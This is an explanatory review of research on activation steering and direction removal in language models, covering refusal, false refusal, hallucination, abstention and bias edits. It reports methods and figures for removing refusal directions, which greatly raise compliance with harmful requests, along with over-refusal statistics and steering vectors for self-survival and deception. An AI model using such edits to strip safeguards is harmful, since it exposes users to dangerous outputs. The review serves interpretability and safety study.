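Training can also reduce refusals without removing the censorship behind them. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in open models, several from Chinese developers. In one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while the answers moved to the maximum of Frank's scale for following the official narrative. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this censorship. Similarly, an edit meant to reduce hallucination could make a model sound less certain while it invents just as much.

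### Removing only the mistaken refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" These false refusals are errors, so removing them is the closest successful case to fixing hallucination, wrong maths answers or unfriendly outputs. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove false refusals and keep the justified ones.

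The plain method for removing false refusals failed because the direction it removed captured refusal in general as well as false refusals. That direction, w, was the average activation for harmless requests that sound harmful minus the average for ordinary harmless requests. Removing it from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost eliminated false refusals, but raised compliance with truly harmful requests from 2.3 to 46.1 per cent.

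So they computed a true-refusal direction from harmful and ordinary harmless requests, scaled it to length one, and called it v. They then took its component out of w:

w′ = w − v(v·w).

This is the removal formula again, applied to a direction instead of an activation. What remains, w′, is at right angles to v, and removing w′ from the model's activations gave these results:

| Model | Harmless but harmful-sounding, ORBench-Hard | Harmless but harmful-sounding, XSTest | Harmful |
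|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 3.2 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 1.6 → 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 |

The numbers are the percentages of requests that each model complied with before and after the edit. Prompts from ORBench-Hard were also used to find the direction, so XSTest is the better check on whether the effect carries over to other prompts. The effect does carry over, though the gain is often smaller. Scores on exam and science questions changed by about one point at most.

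Subtracting only a fraction of the true-refusal component makes the edit stronger. After full subtraction, the edited Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With 80 per cent subtracted, it engaged with the question but advised against doing it, and with 60 per cent it gave ordinary kitchen instructions.

This result is encouraging because it shows that removal can target one kind of mistake within a broader behaviour. However, the method needed a second direction for the refusals worth keeping, and researchers already knew how to find that direction. The edit was also far from complete, as Llama 2 70B still refused about 70 per cent of the ORBench-Hard requests afterwards. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Activations for false refusals vary along more directions than those for justified ones, so a single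 direction may miss much of the signal.

Frank also tried to remove political censorship from four models by removing the direction for political sensitivity. Three of them then gave accurate answers. The fourth hallucinated, substituting the wrong historical events, at a rate of 72 per cent. Frank attributes this to the model's factual knowledge being entangled with the censorship direction.

### Side effects where there is nothing to refuse

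In the original experiments, TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which scores fell. Wollschläger and colleagues ran the same test on seven models, six of which were not in those experiments, and found that removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. Removing their directions instead, which they had chosen partly to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged, reduced this loss by 40 per cent on average. Some of the loss therefore comes from whatever else the difference-in-means direction contains, and not from the loss of refusal itself. Even with the better directions, every model lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points.

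*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model meant for translating and summarising criminal-law material. Removing the refusal direction moved three general benchmarks by at most one point but lowered TruthfulQA by 7.1 points. The edit was also useful, because it cut the share of summaries that sanitised their source from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent.

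A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge, or that the knowledge is intact but the model answers differently. Running a truth probe before and after the edit can help tell which. In informal tests on one Qwen and one Llama model, the probe separated true statements from false ones about as well after the edit as before, but the models favoured popular falsehoods more often, which suggests that their knowledge was intact. A Yi and a Gemma model showed no clear change on either measure, and nobody has yet explained why the models differ.

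One possible explanation is that refusal and truth overlap more in some models than in others. Kazei has some evidence on this from the probe for correct answers described earlier. The probe counted refusals as wrong answers, so in Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 63 per cent of one set of trivia questions, it might have been detecting refusal instead. Leaving out the refused questions reduced the probe's lead over the best prompt-only classifier from 24.9 to 20.8 points. Llama's signal for correctness is therefore mostly separate from refusal, but Kazei found no such clean separation in Qwen3. These results only cover what a probe can detect, so they don't show that the overlap causes the side effect.

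In the largest test outside refusal, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), models predicted each week for 18 weeks whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, using a fixed set of analysts' notes. The models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B, and a publicly available version of each with the refusal direction removed. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly price moves are close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects a bias towards predicting rises or falls more than a difference in skill.

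| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the model's self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The first three effects appeared in both families, but the fourth changed sign, with confidence rising in Qwen and falling by 0.008 in Gemma. That fall is so small that it is safer to say Gemma barely changed. The extra optimism appeared in both falling and rising markets, and it was the only effect that Fafuła had predicted in advance and confirmed. A prediction about very low confidence scores failed, and Fafuła finalised the list of uncertainty words only after the run.

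Poorer instruction-following doesn't explain the shifts, because the two Qwen versions did equally well on the format checks, yet one was clearly more optimistic. But both edited models came from a single maker whose exact procedure isn't fully public, and the study had no models edited along an unrelated direction. These edited models make different decisions from the originals, but that could be because they lost the refusal direction or simply because their weights were altered. The random-direction control that Belrose and colleagues used for parts of speech would help to settle which.

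## What happens when the same recipe is tried on several behaviours at once?

Researchers can only tell whether refusal is unusually easy to remove by trying the same method on other behaviours in the same models. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) did this for refusal, hallucination and social bias. Removing a difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal strongly and reduced bias a little. It did little to reduce hallucination, and made it worse in some models.

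Earlier studies had covered more behaviours, but they added vectors instead of removing directions. They had already found large differences between behaviours.

### Early tests on many behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 on four behaviours besides hallucination, refusal and sycophancy: accepting correction from humans, preferring immediate rewards, favouring its own survival, and siding with other AI systems. On multiple-choice questions, both adding and subtracting the vector moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers in the intended direction for all four.

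The free-text results were weaker. GPT-4's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter model don't fully support Panickssery and colleagues' claim that all seven behaviours moved as intended. On a scale from 0 to 10, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered hallucination from 3.28 to 2.60, and adding it raised the score to 3.84. Refusal stayed between 4.60 and 4.62 in every condition. Subtracting the vector for siding with other AIs raised that behaviour from 0.26 to 0.58 instead of lowering it.

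Subtraction also made the 13-billion-parameter model worse at MMLU exam questions. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability it gave the right answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 0.5, and the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Most of the other vectors also lowered the score when subtracted, to between 0.58 and 0.61, so the loss is probably due largely to subtracting vectors in general rather than to the hallucination vector in particular.

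Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the same method to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality, opinions or attitudes to AI risk. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength λ, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour:

m(λ) = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer).

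A logit is the raw score that a model turns into a probability. The "steerability" is the slope of a straight line fitted to m(λ). A slope of 2 means each unit of the vector raises the preference by 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

An average slope can hide many failures. If the slope is 2 for half the questions and −1 for the other half, the average is 0.5, which looks like weak but successful steering. Tan and colleagues found that, for many of the behaviours that were hard to steer, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions.

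Some of the variation came from the letter assigned to the target answer rather than from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target answer was A or B in the contrast set, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the target was A and others when it was B.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' steerability scores. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. They suggest that a behaviour might not respond because the questions are too few or too poor, because the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a direction, or because what people call one behaviour is several separate ones inside the model.

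They also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unedited model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient, because people usually want steering to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

### Three behaviours in the same models

Siu and colleagues used newer models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), and tested removal as well as addition. For refusal, their contrast set consisted of harmful and harmless instructions, as in the original recipe. They split hallucination and bias into two kinds each:

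- *Intrinsic hallucination* means failing to stick to the text supplied. Some passages contradicted well-known facts, and the model had to answer from the passage anyway. Others contradicted themselves or left out the answer, and the model had to point this out.
- *Extrinsic hallucination* means asserting unsupported facts from memory. The test used questions about facts in Wikipedia.
- *Implicit bias* means relying on stereotypes when answering questions about people.
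- *Explicit bias* means agreeing with toxic statements about demographic groups.

For hallucination, the contrast was between correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote many of the incorrect ones when told either to give a plausible wrong answer or to guess.

They compared five methods:

| Method | How it finds a direction | What it does with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes it at every layer |
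| ACE | Difference in means | Makes an affine edit at one layer |
| CAA | Difference in means between multiple-choice answers | Adds a multiple of it at one layer |
| PCA | Direction along which activations vary most | Adds a multiple of it at one layer |
| LAT | Direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most | Adds a multiple of it at several layers |

DIM is the removal method of the refusal paper, and ACE is the affine edit that Marshall and colleagues proposed.

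PCA and difference-in-means can give very different directions. Suppose activations with the behaviour are (2, 10) and (2, −10), and activations without it are (0, 10) and (0, −10). The difference in means is (2, 0), which separates the two groups perfectly. But the second number varies much more than the first, so PCA gives the direction (0, 1), which doesn't separate them at all.

To measure success, Siu and colleagues divided each improvement by the largest improvement possible. If y is the original score on a dataset and y′ is the score after the edit, with 1 as the best possible score, then

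effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y).

An increase from 0.90 to 0.92 and one from 0.10 to 0.28 both count as 20 per cent, because each closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. For refusal, a perfect score means that the model answers every harmful request, because the edit is meant to stop it refusing.

They measured side effects, which they call entanglement, on all the datasets that the edit wasn't aimed at:

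side effects = √(average of (y′ − y)²).

For example, changes of 0, 0, 0.06 and −0.08 on four other datasets give √(0.01/4) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, and gives large changes more weight.

The standard version of each method also filtered out any edit that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount.

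### Refusal yields, hallucination mostly does not

Removal and the affine edit were both more than 50 per cent effective on refusal in Llama and Qwen. Removal has no standard result in Gemma because every candidate direction failed the filter, so even for refusal, removal isn't always clean in a small model.

No method changed extrinsic hallucination much in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, CAA and PCA improved accuracy by roughly half, but from a very low level. On the validation questions used to choose the settings, Llama still answered only 11 to 12 per cent correctly with these methods. Intrinsic hallucination fell more in some models, especially Llama, where PCA and LAT reduced it substantially.

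No method reached 20 per cent effectiveness on bias. The models already scored well on the bias tests, so either little bias was left or what remained was harder to remove.

Siu and colleagues also divided effectiveness by side effects. These are the ratios for the two methods closest to the original recipe:

| Behaviour | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Removal | no result | 6.70 | 4.62 |
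| Refusal | Affine edit | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Hallucination | Removal | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination | Affine edit | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Bias | Removal | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Bias | Affine edit | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |

Removal made hallucination worse overall in Gemma, which is why its ratio is negative. It helped a little in Llama and Qwen, but the ratios are far below those for refusal. A small effect can still have a high ratio if the side effects are even smaller, which is why removal in Qwen has a better ratio for bias than for refusal.

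For hallucination, the affine edit made almost no difference in Llama and did slightly worse in Gemma, but it gave higher ratios than removal in all three Qwen models. With 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, removal gave ratios of 1.20, −1.89 and 0.49, while the affine edit gave 1.25, 3.17 and 1.20. Removal can fail because zero is the wrong target, and this may explain some of the failures in Qwen. However, removal acts at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target. For refusal, removal gave ratios between 4.62 and 7.63 at all three sizes.

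Part of the weak result on hallucination comes from the filter. The best removal edit for intrinsic hallucination in Gemma scored 40.4 per cent on the validation questions with the filter and 51.8 per cent without it. But dropping the filter often more than doubled the side effects across the benchmark.

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which replaces the filter with a check on each prompt's activations and edits them only if they resemble those of the prompts the edit is meant for. With this check, removal reduced Gemma's hallucinations on self-contradictory passages by 54.5 per cent. This is their best evidence that removal can reduce a kind of hallucination, but it comes from one model and 143 test questions. The model also only had to notice a conflict in the text, which doesn't require knowing any new facts.

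Conditional steering usually balanced effectiveness and side effects better for refusal and hallucination. It worked less well for bias, because questions about bias look so much like ordinary instructions that its check often triggered the edit when it shouldn't have.

### Side effects on manners, morals and politics

The benchmark also measured what the edits did to behaviours they weren't aimed at. These are the average side effects in percentage points, across all five methods and the three main models:

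| Behaviour edited | Social behaviour | Moral judgement | Honesty and misconceptions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Scores on the reasoning tests barely changed. These tests were multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, and the benchmark had no separate test of arithmetic or mathematical word problems.

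The tests of social behaviour cover sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and trying to build a false friendship with the user. Suppressing refusal almost always made models do worse on these tests, and the largest drop was 76 per cent. Scores on sycophancy and false friendship fell most consistently. GPT-4o scored the tests, and its agreement with human judges is only moderate to good, so Siu and colleagues treat the results more as trends than as exact measurements.

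Editing models to stop them refusing lowered their scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent. Llama got much worse on morality and explicit bias, but Qwen hardly changed, so removing refusal doesn't always make a model more toxic or less moral.

Siu and colleagues also asked models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. When they steered against intrinsic hallucination, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, with shifts of up to 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right. The shifts were especially large without the filter. However, under the standard edits Llama gave no valid answer to about two thirds of these questions, and Gemma to about a third, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead of the written answers. An edit can change these probabilities without changing the opinions a model would express in conversation.

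Two edits with the same target can have opposite side effects. In Llama, steering against extrinsic hallucination with PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but steering with CAA increased it. A single edit can also improve some behaviours and worsen others. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, its score rose by as much as 21.2 per cent. Two of the methods that raised the score also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

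Of 990 side effects that could be classed as good or bad, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones were larger, and made up 84 per cent of the total when each effect was squared. The benchmark includes no edits along random directions, so we can't tell how much of this harm any edit of similar size would cause. Answers to open questions were limited to 64 tokens, so the results leave out most of what a model does in a long conversation.

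### Possible reasons for the difference

Siu and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means methods work best when a single direction separates the two groups well. That condition plausibly holds for refusal, where the boundary is sharp and examples are plentiful. Hallucination may not lie along one direction, which could be why PCA and LAT sometimes did better on it. Both methods find the largest variation in the activations, so they might pick up a more spread-out pattern. They might also pick up variation unrelated to the behaviour, as in the example with (0, 1), and so cause more side effects.

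A proposed explanation for the side effects is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features therefore have to overlap, so an edit aimed at one also changes others. For instance, if two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, removing a component of 10 along one changes the component along the other by 3. The amount of overlap could differ between models, which would explain why the same edit has different side effects in Gemma and Llama.

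Siu and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, and they say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Some of the gap between refusal and hallucination could also come from worse examples in the hallucination contrast sets. The refusal direction comes from prompts that the model itself would refuse or answer, while the hallucination directions come largely from wrong answers that another model wrote. Testing this explanation would require contrast sets built from each model's own hallucinations.

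### Inducing fifty behaviours

In a wider survey, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested which of 50 behaviours steering can bring out in Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they wrote five instructions that encouraged the behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or something neutral, and combined each instruction with 20 questions. They added the resulting difference-in-means vector while the model answered new questions, and compared this with telling the model to take on the role.

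GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and hallucination | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegan activists | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In a fifth category, writing style, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters.

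Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen general tendencies but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. But the model must already have had much of this knowledge, since a prompt was enough to make it a convincing Marie Curie. Adding one vector at one layer didn't bring it out. They used the same layer for all 50 behaviours, so some failures might disappear at a different layer. How well the two groups of examples separated did not predict which behaviours would respond.

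Steering also made the answers much worse. Averaged over all the behaviours, relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 82.4 and 78.6 for the two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the target behaviour first became stronger and then weakened, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. A steered model could therefore score well on the target trait while giving answers that had little to do with the user's question.

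Hallucination was one of the easiest behaviours to induce. Steering raised its score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, and Bas and Novak infer that hallucination has a distinct representation that is easy to amplify. But this doesn't show that hallucination can be removed, because their vector came partly from instructions to hallucinate and they only tested adding the vector. Some of the increase could also come from general damage to the model, because a model that produces incoherent text will probably get more facts wrong.

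### Safety, truthfulness and bias together

Removing one fault is less useful if it makes another worse. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), at the German information security centre CISPA, tested this trade-off in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They compared prompts, activation edits and changes to how a model chooses its next word, none of which involve training the model. They measured safety by how often models refused harmful requests, truthfulness by TruthfulQA, and bias by the same stereotype questions as Siu and colleagues.

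They didn't test difference-in-means removal. The closest method was SEA, which uses projections to strengthen what activations share with good examples and suppress what they share with bad ones. They also tested CAA with a sycophancy vector, which was meant to make answers more truthful. Both had small effects on truthfulness, but sometimes did serious damage to free text. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly, and the rating on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks for which another model scored the answers:

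| Model | TruthfulQA: unedited | CAA | SEA | MT-Bench: unedited | CAA | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 8.18 | 1.74 | 7.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 6.96 | 3.36 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 7.50 | 4.83 | 7.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 8.95 | 6.40 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that a model's multiple-choice scores can hold steady while its open-ended answers get much worse. SEA left the largest model's TruthfulQA score almost unchanged, even though its open-ended answers were rated 1.00. The same model's refusal rate fell from 88 per cent to zero, and anyone who counted only stock refusal phrases might think SEA had successfully removed refusal. Similarly, CAA ruined Mistral's open-ended answers without changing its MMLU score.

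A version of SEA aimed at bias raised accuracy on the stereotype questions by about 2 to 3 percentage points in Mistral and Llama 2. In Llama 3.1, it lowered accuracy by 11 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one. The settings came from earlier work, and Si and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own, so better settings might avoid some of this loss.

Si and colleagues' results give only weak support for their recommendation to use activation edits to improve truthfulness and reduce bias. The largest gains in truthfulness came from ROSE, which doesn't edit activations. It runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad answers, then lowers the probability of the words that prompt makes more likely. In all four models, ROSE raised TruthfulQA scores, by 3 to 14 points, but lowered accuracy on the stereotype questions. Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations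 of prompts, SEA and output methods on Llama 2. Some improved safety and truthfulness, and others improved truthfulness and reduced bias, but none did all three.

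## Can hallucination be removed?

When Siu and colleagues removed a hallucination direction, it helped a little in two models and made things worse in a third. One possible reason is that people use the word "hallucination" for several failures with different causes:

- The model doesn't have the fact, for example because its training data never mentioned a minor footballer's birthplace.
- The model has the fact but states something else, such as a popular misconception.
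- The user has supplied a text with the answer in it, and the model ignores the text.
- The model bluffs when it could say that it doesn't know.

When a model hallucinates, it often lacks a fact and guesses anyway, and these two problems need different fixes. Removing a direction only deletes part of an activation, so it can't supply missing facts, such as the birthplaces of thousands of footballers. At best, it could make the model stop guessing.

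Removing a direction is more likely to work when the model already has the right answer. If some direction pushes the model to repeat a popular misconception, or to rely on its memory instead of the supplied text, removing that direction might let it answer correctly. This case is most like refusal, where the model could answer all along.

Bluffing is the opposite of refusal, because the model answers when it should decline. Researchers call declining for lack of a reliable answer "abstention". *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines this to include saying "I don't know", expressing high uncertainty in other ways, and pointing out a problem with the question, and later tests have used the same definition. To stop a model bluffing, we might have to strengthen a direction instead of removing one. Whether that would work depends on how models come to decline.

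### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that mark whether a model knows about a person or thing. Their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, shares two authors with the refusal paper. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. The two groups therefore reflected what each model could recall, unlike Siu and colleagues' contrast sets.

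They then took the sparse-autoencoder features of the activation at the last token of each name. To find one that marks unknown names, they gave each feature a score:

separation = share of unknown names where it is active − share of known names where it is active.

Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature on four types of name by subtracting the share of known names on which it was active from the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown players and 10 per cent of known ones scores 0.8 for players. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so if this feature scores only 0.3 for songs, its overall score is at most 0.3. This favours features that work for any kind of name. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known names.

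The best features were in the middle layers. The one for known names was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown names was active on a player called Wilson Brown and on "Turquoise Submarine". Each feature has a direction, which the researchers could add or remove.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown names. The unedited model declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline nearly all of them, for all four types of name. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and removing the unknown-name direction with the weight edit from the refusal paper made it decline far less often.

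So removing a single direction makes the model hallucinate more, because it stops saying "I don't know" but still doesn't have the fact. Ferrando and colleagues counted stock phrases for declining, not invented answers, but a model that answers a question about a player it doesn't know is usually inventing the answer.

The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had to add a large vector, about twice as long as the activation.

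Adding the unknown-name direction also has a drawback, because it seems to interfere with recall as well as encouraging the model to decline. Models recall facts partly through attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads in the later layers fetch facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token more when the model knows the name. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names. In one example, the edited model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

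A model can also know a name without knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that could predict errors when a model did answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best predictor was active on texts about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Using it to pick out the wrong answer from a pair of one wrong and one right would work about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They didn't test whether steering along this feature would prevent errors.

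### Declining as the default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. They found a group of "can't answer" features that almost any chat prompt switches on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it.

For example, the model declined to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays because nothing suppressed its "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "known answer" features suppressed them and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

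They also examined a hallucination that arose without any editing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The unedited model also answered that it couldn't name a paper when the question was about a less well-known researcher.

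A toy version shows what different edits would do to this mechanism. Let F be the familiarity of a name, and let the "can't answer" signal be D = 5 − F. Suppose the model declines whenever D is above 2, and knows the answer only for the famous name:

| Name | Unedited | D removed (set to 0) | D raised by 2 | D raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, F = 0 | 5: declines | 0: invents | 7: declines | 11: declines |
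| Half-familiar, F = 4 | 1: invents | 0: invents | 3: declines | 7: declines |
| Famous, F = 8 | −3: answers | 0: answers | −1: answers | 3: declines |

Removing the "can't answer" signal makes the model invent answers about the unknown name too. Raising the signal by 2 stops the invented answers and keeps the right one, but raising it by 6 stops the right one as well. Removing familiarity instead sets F to 0 for every name. This stops all the invented answers, but D is then 5 even for the famous name, so the model never answers.

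Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the edits had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The Anthropic researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Even so, both studies suggest that the way to fix bluffing is to strengthen the model's tendency to decline by the right amount. A fixed push can separate good answers from bad ones only if the model's own signal already partly separates them. In the toy version, no push can separate a half-familiar name from a famous one if both have the same F.

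### Does removing refusal also remove "I don't know"?

Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction left many refusals of impossible or incomplete requests in place. This suggests that abstaining from questions a model can't answer is at least partly separate from refusing harmful requests. If both used the same direction, removing it would also lead the model to make up answers more often.

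The most direct test is in Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?*, which computed one difference-in-means direction in Llama 3.1 8B for refusing harmful requests and another for answering "I don't know", then tested whether removing one affected the other behaviour. Removing the safety direction, at the most effective setting, cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 16 per cent. The rate of "I don't know" answers went from 82 to 88 per cent, a change small enough to be noise, so on this evidence a model can lose its safety refusals and still admit ignorance.

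Removing the direction for abstention had only a weak effect, even though a linear probe on the same kind of activations was 100 per cent accurate on new examples. Ferrando and colleagues got a stronger effect from removing the unknown-name direction, but they used a much smaller model and found the direction by a different method.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, got a different result by subtracting directions. They built closely matched pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the safety direction also made the model abstain less on questions about invented things. Given a question about a made-up film character, the original model replied that it didn't recognise the character and requested clarification, while the edited model named an actress who doesn't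 exist. Random vectors had no such effect. Itai and colleagues measured only whether the model abstained, so we don't know how often the edited model made up an answer.

The difference between removal and subtraction may explain the disagreement. Suppose a question about an invented film has a component of 1 along the safety direction. Removal lowers the component to 0, so the activation hardly changes. Itai and colleagues subtracted a vector of length 16, which would lower the component to −15. So two behaviours that are nearly separate under removal could still interfere with each other under subtraction. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models and questions.

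Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found the reverse interference. They computed one abstention direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer, unsolvable maths problems, and questions with false premises. Subtracting this direction mostly stopped the models abstaining on such questions, but also weakened their refusals of harmful requests.

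Findings also differ on how similar the two directions are. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a large overlap using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt is about something that doesn't exist, one is about something real but sensitive, and two are harmless versions that the model should answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) instead looked at questions that can't have an answer. Models represented this impossibility internally but often answered anyway, and the direction representing it was almost at a right angle to the safety direction.

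| Study | What the model should decline | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond its knowledge | 0.05 on average in Llama |
| *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* | Questions that can't have an answer | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented things | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about things that don't exist | 0.70 to 0.79 |

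Some of this spread probably comes from the contrast sets. Son and colleagues kept the topic the same within each set, so a request about something invented can still look sensitive, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number. A model might decline it partly for safety reasons, which would make the two directions more alike. Son and colleagues' figure also comes from the layer where the directions agreed most, while Aaliyan's is an average over all layers.

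Son and colleagues propose that a model's earlier layers determine that it will decline, and its last layers determine the reason. They found that the shared direction made general words such as "sorry" more likely, while the difference between the two directions separated words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. They steered the model only by adding directions, so their results don't show what removing the shared direction would do.

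Together, these studies suggest that a model can still say "I don't know" after refusal is removed, but that it isn't safe to assume this for a particular model and edit. Anyone who removes refusal would have to check how the model handles questions it can't answer.

### Steering towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt to make a model more truthful by steering, came before the refusal paper. It targeted cases where the model has the right answer but gives a different one, and used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions.

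Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. The probes did about 40 percentage points better than the model's own answers, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model contained information about truth that it wasn't using. But judging an answer is easier than producing one, so not all of that gap is knowledge the model could have expressed in its answers.

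They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them, and shifted each head's output x while the model wrote its answer:

x′ = x + ασθ.

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the edit moves the head's output by 3 units along θ. This method adds vectors and removes nothing. Li and colleagues tried several ways to find θ, and the difference in means worked best. Using the difference in means raised LLaMA's main score from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, while the probe's direction raised it to 34.8 and a random direction to 31.2.

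The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Dividing the main score by the share of truthful answers gives the share that were informative, shown in the last column for two chat models based on LLaMA:

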